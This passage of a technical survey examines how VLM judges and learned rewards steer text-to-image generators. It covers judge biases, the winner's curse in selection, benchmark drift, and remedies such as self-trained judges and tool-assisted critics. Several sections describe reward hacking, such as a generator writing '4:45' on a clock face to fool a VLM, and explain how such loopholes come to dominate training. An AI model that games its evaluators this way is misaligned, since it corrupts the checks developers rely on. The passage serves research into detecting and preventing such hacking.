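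Averages can hide errors about counts and positions, because a judge can match the human average by wrongly passing as many images as it wrongly fails. Kamath and colleagues report that the VLM's average scores for each skill mostly followed the human ones, except on verbs such as "chasing", where the VLM was stricter. In Bhatnagar's human checks, the VLM evaluator missed most of the trained generator's lead on positions. Vatsa, Bharati and Singh complain more broadly in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a survey of counting, negation and spatial relations, that evaluation metrics score images on whether they look plausible rather than on whether they meet the prompt's constraints.

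Judges seem able to assess text in images to some extent. The supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) reports that judges agreed with people on 54 to 83% of text-based edits, depending on the judge, compared with 49 to 72% on one set of general edits. These figures don't show whether a judge would notice a single malformed letter.

Preferences for irrelevant features are easier to demonstrate. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025) tested whether adding visual features to images would unfairly raise judges' scores, and every judge it tested was susceptible. Judges of written answers have similar biases. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 compare solutions to visual reasoning problems, it agreed with people 88.2% of the time if the better solution included an image, but only 38.9% if it was text alone. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that judges favoured informative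 answers over true ones. In one example, a judge made this error even though the same VLM, when asked directly, answered that the image didn't reveal the name in question. A loop in which a VLM chooses between written critiques could have the same problem.

The effect of image order depends on how the loop presents each pair. Hu and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and counted both verdicts, so a judge that always chose the first image would score 50%. But if a loop always shows the newest image second and its judge favours the first image, the loop will tend to keep the old image even when the new one is better.

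### Why the winning image is often overrated

A judge can be accurate on random images and still overrate the ones it selects. Suppose the quality of a generator's images for one prompt follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the judge's score is the quality plus an independent error, also with a variance of 1. On random images, the errors average zero and the score correlates with quality at 0.71.

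Suppose the judge now picks the highest-scoring of 16 images. On average, the winner's score is 2.50 above the mean, but its quality is only 1.25 above the mean. The other half of the apparent gain is judge error. The judge is as accurate as before, but images it overrates are more likely to win.

Searches stronger than best-of-N can steer towards images that the judge overrates. Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025) developed one in *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*. It uses a flow map, a network that jumps from a noisy, half-finished image almost directly to the finished one. The judge can therefore score a sharp preview even at an early step, and its gradient can steer the image from the start. On one benchmark, the search scored 75.6 with 58% of the computation that best-of-256 needed to reach 73.8.

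One of Sabour and colleagues' prompts asked for an analog clock showing exactly 4:45. The search found that writing "4:45" on the clock face was enough to get the VLM's approval. Sabour and colleagues recommend making the yes/no question detailed enough to rule out such loopholes. For the clock, it could ask where each hand points. But this only closes the loopholes a developer has thought of, so somebody still has to look at the images to find the others.

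Images that exploit such a loophole can come to dominate a generator's output even if they are extremely rare at first. Suppose 1% of a generator's clocks show 4:45, and 0.01% show another time but have "4:45" written on them. The judge gives 0.90 to the correct clocks, 0.99 to those with written digits and 0 to the rest, so it makes a serious mistake on one in 10,000 random images. Under the formula for the optimum p*, the extra 0.09 multiplies the ratio of clocks with written digits to correct clocks by e^(0.09/β), which is about 8,100 when β = 0.01. Training therefore raises that ratio from 1:100 to 81:1.

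### Four rewards, one kind of damage

Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving, or while harming, what the reward was meant to measure. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) studied it by training the unified model Janus-Pro with four rewards: HPS, which predicts human preferences; the object detector Grounding DINO; ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and a combination of HPS and the detector. They trained for about 3,000 steps and tracked eight automatic measures of quality and prompt-following.

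Each reward mainly improved the measures most similar to it. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated colours and images that matched their prompts less well, and scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or ORM produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, which scored lower on aesthetics. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier gains, but the colours were still too strong.

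All four rewards also led to the same kind of artefacts, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues tested whether these and several other rewards could detect such artefacts, using 202 pairs of images. Each pair had one clean image and one with artefacts, both for the same prompt.

| Reward | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Image with artefacts scored higher |
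|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS did barely better than chance, and Aesthetic Score did worse. Grounding DINO and ORM each gave both images the same score in more than 70% of the pairs. Such ties neither encourage nor discourage the generator from producing artefacts.

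ArtifactReward, in the last row of the table, is the proposed remedy. It asks an unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts and uses the probability of "no" as the reward. An automatic search chooses the question's wording, using about 200 labelled images to find the version that best separates clean images from damaged ones. The judge needs no training, but the method still needs those labels. If some of the labelled images also appear in the 202 pairs, the table overstates how well the method works.

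Adding ArtifactReward improved realism in every training run. On the benchmark WISE, where GPT-4o evaluates the images, the realism score of the smaller Janus-Pro rose from 0.45 to 0.58 in the run with HPS and from 0.41 to 0.56 in the run with the detector. The beauty score fell from 0.61 to 0.55 in the HPS run.

On the same benchmark, however, the smaller model's realism score was only 0.36 before any training, so GPT-4o judged its images more realistic after training with any of the original rewards. Either other improvements outweighed the artefacts, or GPT-4o overlooks artefacts too. But with the larger Janus-Pro, HPS lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47. The test on 202 pairs, rather than the benchmark, is therefore the best evidence of a shared blind spot.

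### Benchmarks that fall behind

An evaluator can also become less accurate as generators change, even if none of them is trained against it. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. They collected more than 23,000 human judgements of images made from GenEval's prompts and compared them with GenEval's scores.

| Generator | GenEval's score | Share correct according to people |
|---|---|---|
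| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| BAGEL | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval ranks Gemini behind Qwen-Image and BAGEL, while people rank it first. GenEval's error is also much larger than the two- or three-point gains that many papers report.

The detector learned from older photographs, in which dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them. When BAGEL drew a table differently, the detector didn't recognise it. GenEval's geometric rules also cause errors. A correct image of a suitcase under a table may fail because the two objects' bounding boxes overlap too much.

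*EPIC* (2026), which describes a method for controlling generators at test time, used GPT-5.5 to check 227 of its images that GenEval had rejected. GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them met the prompt's requirements. This is consistent with the human study, but the checker was a model, and the check covered only rejected images, so it couldn't find any that GenEval had wrongly accepted.

Unlike reward hacking, which inflates the scores of bad images, drift of this kind lowers the scores of good generators. The two can combine if a developer uses the outdated detector as a reward. Training would then favour tables that look like those in the old photographs, and the score would rise even if people found the new images no more correct.

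Replacing the detector with a VLM doesn't solve the problem permanently. Kamath and colleagues tested VQAScore, which asks one question about the whole prompt, with three generations of Qwen models. Each model agreed well with human judgments of generators released before it and less well with judgments of later ones. Asking about each part of the prompt separately reduced this decline, though they warn that it could still appear over a longer period.

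### When the judge and the evaluator make the same mistakes

Selection makes it risky to use related models as judge and evaluator. In the example with 16 images, suppose that half of the variance of the judge's error comes from mistakes that the evaluator also makes, such as a liking for bright colours. The true gain in quality is 1.25, but different evaluators would report different gains:

| Evaluator | Reported gain |
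|---|---|
| Shares none of the judge's errors | 1.25 |
| Shares half of the error variance | 1.87 |
| The judge itself | 2.50 |

An evaluator that shares half of the judge's error variance overstates the generator's gain by 50%, even if it is as accurate on random images as an evaluator whose errors are unrelated to the judge's.

The effect of using a critic and an evaluator from the same model family varies in practice. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* tested Hindsight Twins on three generators, with a critic from the same family as the official evaluator. Only Qwen-Image showed a larger gain with that evaluator than with one from another family.

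VLMs from different families can also make the same errors. In Bhatnagar's study, a VLM from another family was almost as likely as the original evaluator to accept wrong images that a VLM had picked. The safest check is to have people label some of the selected images and compare the evaluator's judgments with their labels.

### Harm that the training prompts don't reveal

A loop can also improve results on its training prompts while worsening results on other prompts. Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, found signs of this in a similar loop that trained VLMs to answer questions about images instead of training image generators. A VLM wrote four answers to each question, and a Gemini model scored them without knowing the correct answer. Training then made the highest-scoring answer more probable and the lowest-scoring one less probable.

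This procedure raised accuracy on MathVista, a set of visual maths problems, by 9.6 points on the training questions and 8.0 on new ones. The result was different on MMMU, which covers many academic subjects. The table shows the average change in percentage points over six combinations of VLM and judge.

| How training chose the better answer | Training questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's scores | +3.5 | −1.4 |
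| Gemini's scores, confident choices only | +5.9 | +1.0 |
| The correct answers | +6.7 | +0.8 |

A developer who tested only on the training questions would have concluded that the training worked. Even training on the correct answers produced only a small gain on new questions, so the judge was not the main reason that the gains failed to carry over, although its errors did turn that small gain into a small loss.

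The worst errors are reversals, where the judge prefers a wrong answer to a right one. At the start of training, a reversed pair pushes the weights in exactly the opposite direction from the correct pair. Lin therefore kept only pairs whose winning answer scored at least 0.9. For one combination, this lowered the share of reversals from 12.0% to 4.6%. Selecting pairs by the gap in scores didn't work, probably because the gap can be large when the loser is terrible, even if the winner is wrong.

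The loss is uncertain because the test used only 200 new questions and accuracy fell in only four of the six combinations. The filter's benefit is more consistent, since filtered training beat unfiltered training in all six. This is a reason to test image generators on new prompts as well as with a different evaluator.

### Do larger judges resist exploitation?

In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues claim that large judges mostly solve reward hacking. They trained judges with 1 to 26 billion parameters and found that the generator's rewards varied more late in training when the judge was larger. They interpret the higher variance as a sign that the generator is still exploring and hasn't settled on uniform images that score well. They also report that larger judges led to better images.

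The better images are evidence in favor of larger judges, but the variance is poor evidence about hacking. Suppose a judge passes or fails each image, and a is the share that passes. The variance of the reward is then a(1 − a), which falls from 0.25 when half the images pass to about 0.05 when 95% do. It falls in this way whether the images pass because they are correct or because they fool the judge. Random errors by the judge would also keep the variance high. The scoring method affects the variance too. Of two judges with two billion parameters, the one that gave the probability of "yes" kept more variance than the one with a separate scoring layer.

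*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that rewards which predict human preferences poorly are easier to exploit. CLIP predicted people's choices 60.3% of the time, compared with 72.9% for HPS, 87.6% for a reward called ICT and 88.5% for one called HP. After 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, the CLIP score rose by 7.3%, but HPS fell by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%.

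However, ICT rose by 6.2%, even though it predicts human choices almost as well as HP does. The images may have matched their prompts better while becoming less attractive, but a developer who relied on ICT alone would have had no warning that anything was getting worse.

Ba and colleagues also argue that adding more rewards only partly suppresses hacking, which agrees with Hong and colleagues' results. Even with Ba and colleagues' own method, only 17.1% of images improved on all four rewards at once, although people preferred its images in nearly 80% of comparisons.

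Larger judges aren't always more accurate, either. In *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, the Qwen3-VL judge with 235 billion parameters agreed with people on 62.0% of image pairs, slightly less than the 64.1% of the 32-billion-parameter version. Huang and colleagues also found that the 235-billion-parameter judge trained BAGEL less well than two smaller ones. A larger judge may well be harder to exploit, but the variance of its rewards can't establish that. A proper test would be to train the same generator with judges of several sizes, continue well past the best result, and have people label images at regular intervals. A judge resists hacking if the human labels keep improving along with its scores.

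### Loss of variety

A generator can lose variety even when the judge makes no errors. A judge that scores one image at a time cannot penalise the generator for repeating the same good picture. Bhatnagar measured a loss of variety after training, even among correct images.

The average reward doesn't reveal this loss. Sabour and colleagues demonstrated it with a simple model that produces points in a plane instead of images. The points originally formed a ring, and the reward was highest where a zigzag pattern crossed it. Three search methods all reached an average reward between 0.97 and 0.98. The method using the flow map covered the whole zigzag, while the other two crowded their points into a few small blobs. The flow-map method scored 0.03 on a standard measure of distance from the intended distribution, and the others scored 3.5 and 3.7.

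Benchmarks that score images one by one can even favour a generator with less variety. In the image experiments by Sabour and colleagues, best-of-N with FLUX.1 Schnell, a faster generator, got the highest overall score, ahead of both methods described above. They attribute its success to a training method that gives up some variety for better individual images.

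## Judges that improve without labels, and checks from outside the loop

A generator that trains for long enough tends to find the errors its judge keeps making. Further improvement requires either a judge that learns to avoid those errors or evidence from another source, such as depth measurements or reference images.

### Training a judge on deliberate mistakes

Training a judge without human labels requires pairs of answers where one is known to be better. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, create these pairs by having the model write a worse answer on purpose. Their judge starts as Llama-3.2-11B, a VLM with 11 billion parameters. It compares written answers about images, not generated images.

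The model starts each round by making the pairs. For captions and other long answers, it describes an image and then inserts errors into a description. In one example, it changed modern skyscrapers to colonial buildings in a quiet suburb. For questions with short answers, the model answers each question 16 times. If at least five answers agree, the most common one counts as better, and a randomly chosen different answer counts as worse.

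The current judge then compares the answers in each pair and explains its choice. Lin and colleagues keep the explanation only if the judge picks the intended answer regardless of which answer is shown first. They fine-tune the judge on these explanations and use the new judge in the next round.

Over four rounds of training, the judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 0.383 to 0.538 (the paper's summary gives 0.51). That nearly matches the 90-billion-parameter model from the same family (0.539) but is well below GPT-4o (0.624). The benchmark consists of pairs, so guessing would score about 0.5. The judge therefore went from worse than guessing to slightly better. On a second benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, its accuracy rose only from 0.499 to 0.539.

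| Benchmark and domain | Before | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 0.304 | 0.514 |
| VL-RewardBench, general | 0.297 | 0.503 |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 0.549 | 0.596 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, questions about images | 0.565 | 0.689 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, knowledge | 0.506 | 0.556 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, reasoning | 0.517 | 0.531 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, safety | 0.317 | 0.329 |
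| Multimodal RewardBench, general | 0.590 | 0.591 |

Safety probably improved so little because none of the deliberate mistakes involved harmful content. The general score stayed flat overall, but it rose from 0.54 to 0.64 on one source of questions and fell from 0.58 to 0.52 on another with more varied photographs. The judge seems to have learned to catch errors like those it practised on, in similar images.

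Using the most common answer worked about 9% better than using the correct answer from the dataset on the two domains where short answers matter most, partly because more pairs passed the filter. But when the most common answer is wrong, this procedure trains the judge to prefer that wrong answer.

The filter also limits what the judge can learn, much as a generator's own samples limit a training loop. If the judge never reaches the intended verdict on a pair, that pair contributes nothing. Only 19% of the data passed the filter at first, but 43% passed by the fourth round.

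### One model that asks, answers and draws

Thawkar, Venkatraman and colleagues (2026) train the judge and the generator together in *Ask, Solve, Generate*. One unified model fills three roles, each with its own small set of add-on weights. The proposer writes questions about images, the solver answers them, and the generator produces images. They train the model on 10,000 images without captions or labels.

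Suppose the proposer asks how many padded poles a photograph shows. The solver answers seven times, each time with a differently worded instruction. If p_a is the share of the seven that give answer a, their disagreement is

H = −Σ_a p_a ln p_a

If five of the solver's seven answers are "five" and two are "four", the entropy H is about 0.60. If all seven agree, H is 0. The proposer earns a reward for questions of medium difficulty, and the solver earns one for giving the most common answer.

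This reward can detect inconsistent answers, but it misses mistakes that the solver repeats every time. If there are five poles and the solver answers "four" all seven times, H is 0, just as it would be if every answer were "five". Thawkar and colleagues confirmed that H stays near zero in both cases, so they add a second measure, the solver's uncertainty about the next token, which is higher when the solver is consistently wrong. But this measure only affects which questions the proposer learns to generate, and the solver is still rewarded for matching its own most common answer.

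To train the generator, the solver captions a photograph, the generator draws a new image from the caption, and the solver answers the same questions about both pictures. The reward depends mainly on how many answers match. It can detect a missing object or a changed colour, but it can miss a difference if the solver repeatedly makes the same kind of error. If the photograph shows two cats and the new image shows three, one of them half hidden behind a chair, a solver that overlooks the hidden cat will answer "two" both times.

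Training raised the GenEval scores of three unified models by three points each: BLIP3o from 84 to 87, BAGEL from 82 to 85, and VARGPT from 53 to 56. BAGEL also gained an average of 2.6 points across six tests of image understanding, so its judgement improved somewhat. The next table compares ways of scheduling the training.

| What was trained | BLIP3o, GenEval | BAGEL, GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84 | 82 |
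| Generator only | 86 | 83 |
| Proposer and solver first, then generator | 85 | 83 |
| All three in alternation | 87 | 85 |

The evidence that self-training the judge helps the generator is weak. Training the generator with a fixed judge produced two of the three points that BLIP3o gained and one of those that BAGEL gained. Improving the judge first and then training the generator did no better. This is hard to explain if the better judge caused the gain, although the generator may have had fewer training steps in that run. In the study by Huang and colleagues, BAGEL gained 5.5 points on GenEval with its own fixed understanding branch as judge, though with different prompts and a different training algorithm.

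### How well do VLMs check their own answers?

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aha Moment Revisited*, give a reason for caution about any loop in which a VLM checks itself. They tested five VLMs with two to seven billion parameters, all trained with reinforcement learning to reason about images. Each model answered each visual maths problem four or eight times, and the final answer was either the most common one or the one the model itself judged best.

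The most common answer was right more often in 19 of the 20 comparisons. Checking lowered VLAA-Thinker-3B's accuracy on geometry problems from 44.2% with a single answer to 27.5% when it chose among four. Wu and colleagues explain that the model tended to solve the problem again when asked to choose, so the drop partly reflects a failure to follow the instruction.

They also report that the models judged better without seeing the image, but in their results, hiding it helped in ten comparisons, hurt in nine and made no difference in one. Even so, a judge that does about equally well without the image can't be getting much information from it.

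These results don't transfer directly to image generation. Checking a geometry solution takes most of the work of solving it, but a model can count the cats in a picture without drawing them. Majority voting doesn't work for pictures either, because no two are the same. The earlier comparison of DreamLLM's verdicts with random scores showed that even a weak self-judge can help train a generator to get attributes right.

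More recent results are somewhat better. In *When to Rethink* (2026), Zhu, Zhu and colleagues had three small VLMs answer questions and judge whether each answer was right. If a model judged its answer wrong, it tried again, up to three answers in total. The table shows average accuracy in percent over five benchmarks, which include tables, medical images and science questions.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-2B |
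|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 55.1 | 60.5 | 56.5 |
| Most common of several answers | 55.9 | 61.2 | 57.2 |
| Untrained self-check | 57.5 | 63.6 | 59.4 |
| Trained self-check | 63.1 | 68.6 | 65.2 |

Here the untrained self-check beat the majority vote, perhaps because a "no" prompted a new attempt instead of a choice among old ones. The verdicts were right 69 to 72% of the time, but verdict accuracy is less impressive when the questions are easy. On ScienceQA, the smaller Qwen model's verdicts were right 82.9% of the time, but always saying "yes" would have been right 79.8% of the time, because that share of its single answers was correct.

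After training, the verdicts were right 77 to 80% of the time. Zhu and colleagues ask five different yes/no questions about each answer and average the probabilities of "yes". If each question has an error variance of σ² and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of K questions has an error variance of

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

With ρ = 0.5, five questions reduce the variance only to 0.6σ², and adding more can't bring it below 0.5σ², because the shared errors remain. The training also used the correct answers to the questions, so it doesn't show that a VLM can become a reliable judge of itself without labels.

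### Measuring positions instead of guessing them

*Getting Space Right* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge tools for checking spatial relations. Given a prompt for a palm tree closer to the camera than a blue beach umbrella, the judge, SpatialCritic, splits the prompt into separate claims and marks those it can't settle by looking. For the distance claim, one vision model outlines the tree and the umbrella, and another estimates how far away each is. The VLM reads these measurements before giving a verdict. It follows a fixed routine for common relations and chooses its own sequence of tools for unusual ones.

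To test the judge, Tan and colleagues built 5,572 pairs of images in which one image breaks a requirement of the prompt, spatial or otherwise. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the correct image.

| Judge | All pairs | Left, right, above, below | Depth | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2, trained on human preferences | 83.1 | 46.8 | 67.6 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.9 | 48.1 | 58.3 | 67.7 |
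| Qwen3-VL-235B | 93.3 | 67.1 | 68.5 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with tools | 92.9 | 79.7 | 88.0 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with tools and training | 95.1 | 81.0 | 90.7 | 81.5 |

On simple positions, the ordinary 8B judge did no better than guessing. Tools raised its accuracy by more than 30 points, which is far too large a gain to be luck, even with apparently only 79 pairs in this category. Tools helped much more than size, since the 235B model without them got only 67.1% of these pairs right.

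The training step still relies on some human labeling. Tan and colleagues made 4,389 training pairs by changing one requirement in a prompt and generating an image from each version, and people then removed the faulty pairs. But most of the improvement came from the tools, before this training.

A better judge chose better images. When it picked among several images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the overall score on a spatial benchmark rose from 70.8 to 74.4, and the position score from 66.6 to 73.3. When the much larger VLM GLM-5.3-Flash picked, the overall score was only 71.8.

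The results for training a generator are less clear. The table compares different rewards used with the same algorithm, Flow-GRPO. "Average" is the mean of seven prompt-following scores, and "spatial" is the score among them that most directly covers spatial relations.

| Reward | Stable Diffusion, average | Stable Diffusion, spatial | BAGEL, average | BAGEL, spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 78.4 | 65.0 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
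| GenEval's detector | 51.9 | 48.1 | 77.5 | 62.3 |
| GenEval 2's questions | 81.2 | 68.4 | 80.5 | 65.6 |
| SpatialCritic | 81.9 | 67.0 | 83.7 | 73.1 |
| SpatialCritic with a curriculum | 83.9 | 69.5 | 86.5 | 77.8 |

Used alone, the better judge brought modest gains, and it did worse than GenEval 2's questions on Stable Diffusion's spatial score. BAGEL gained most from the curriculum, which trains single skills such as counting and position before moving to prompts that combine them. This again suggests that the judge's accuracy is only part of what limits a generator.

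Training on GenEval's detector caused a collapse. In Bhatnagar's study, a generator trained with the same detector did well on new prompts, but those prompts followed GenEval's templates. The prompts here are more varied.

Qwen3-VL-235B evaluated these training runs, but it is less accurate on positions than the judge that supplied the reward. It could have missed some of the improvement or reported improvement that didn't happen, and only human labels could show which.

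### Reference images and a judge that keeps learning

In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) retrain the judge alongside the generator, as in adversarial training. The judge learns to distinguish the generator's images from high-quality reference images, and the generator earns a reward when the judge mistakes its images for references. If the generator starts producing strong colours because they raise its score, the judge can learn to treat them as a sign of a generated image.

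In the label-free version, the judge is DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, with a small scoring layer h on top. DINOv2 stays frozen, and only the layer learns, by minimising the average of

max(0, 1 − h(reference)) + max(0, 1 + h(generated))

This pushes reference images' scores above 1 and generated images' scores below −1. The reward combines a score for the whole image with scores for randomly chosen patches, so it covers both composition and texture.

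Training Stable Diffusion 3 this way raised its GenEval score from 0.61 to 0.69 and its accuracy at rendering text from 0.59 to 0.69. In pairwise comparisons, expert evaluators preferred the trained generator's images for their aesthetics 72.4% of the time.

Mao and colleagues generated the reference images with Qwen-Image, a stronger model, rather than using photographs, so the loop passes on some of that model's ability. The experts preferred the adversarial version to one simply fine-tuned on the references more than 70% of the time, for both aesthetics and quality. The DINOv2 reward doesn't take the prompt as input, so it can reject a picture of badly drawn cats but can't check whether it shows the number of cats the prompt asked for.

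The same idea can repair a judge trained on human preferences. PickScore predicts which of two images people would choose, and generators can exploit it. Mao and colleagues retrained PickScore to prefer the reference images whenever the generator's images scored higher on average, which they took as a sign of reward hacking. Retraining barely changed the final PickScore (22.78, against 22.82 with a frozen judge), but the experts preferred the new images for quality 70% of the time, so it had removed some damage that the score didn't measure.

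### Checklists and comparisons with the untrained generator

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, combine human preferences with several checks that need no human votes. The preference reward is a 27-billion-parameter VLM they trained on about five million votes from Arena, a website where people compare images from two models. When they trained a generator on this reward alone, the reward kept rising while the images stopped improving and then got worse.

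The other rewards use rubrics, checklists that a language model writes in advance for each prompt. One checklist has about 18 questions on what the prompt asks for, and the reward is the share that a VLM answers with "yes". A second checklist penalises unwanted additions, but only for prompts that call for a literal reading. For a prompt such as a country road in an Impressionist style, adding flowers is a reasonable choice and is not penalised.

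Further checks cover known forms of reward hacking. Garbled text is visible in a single image, but a gradual drift in style is harder to judge that way. For example, the generator had started to make cartoons look too photorealistic. To detect such drift, the VLM compares the new image with one that the frozen base model made from the same prompt, viewing the pair in both orders. The base model provides a fixed point of comparison without human labels, but the comparison can't reveal faults that the base model already had.

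A detected fault cancels any benefit from the preference reward. If z is an image's preference score relative to the batch, and v is 1 when a check finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the score becomes

z_new = z − v · max(z, 0)

An image with z = 1.5 and garbled text therefore drops to 0, while one with z = −0.8 stays at −0.8. There is no bonus for avoiding a fault, so the generator can't raise its reward by learning to avoid triggering the fault detectors.

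The full recipe raised the Arena rating of FLUX.2-dev from 1133 to 1202. On the usual Elo scale, a 69-point lead means winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Ideogram-4 rose from 1204 to 1224, a gain close to the margin of error. Both gains come from the full recipe, so they don't show what the rubrics would achieve without the five million votes. Because Arena voters supplied both the training signal and the final evaluation, the results are good evidence of those voters' preferences but weaker evidence of prompt-following.

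### What human labels still add

Mao and colleagues made the most direct comparison of label-free and human-trained rewards by training Stable Diffusion 3 with each. Experts preferred the image quality of the model trained with the label-free DINOv2 reward over that of the model trained with the human-trained PickScore 93.5% of the time. But the DINOv2 judge kept learning from reference images, while PickScore stayed fixed. Retraining PickScore with references also helped, so the result reflects updating the judge as much as the difference in human labels. For video, *Diffusion-DRF* also beat a reward trained on human preferences, but it used real footage to do so.

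Judges trained on human preferences also seem to learn little about spatial relations, perhaps because people choosing the image they like better hardly notice how objects are positioned relative to each other. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, choosing images with PickScore left the spatial benchmark score at 70.8, the same as with no selection. HPSv3, a newer preference model, raised it only to 71.3, compared with 74.4 for SpatialCritic.

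Preference labels are more useful for qualities that are hard to put into a checklist, such as how pleasant a picture is to look at. Even for these qualities, a reward trained on millions of votes needed protection against reward hacking. That protection also depended on people, because Ban and colleagues had to notice the garbled text and the photorealistic cartoons before they could write checks for them.

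Labels that record whether an image is correct, rather than which image is nicer, can expose an error that the judge, the generator and an automatic evaluator all share. A developer also needs far fewer of them than preference votes. Bhatnagar's first human check covered 796 images, whereas the Arena reward used five million votes.
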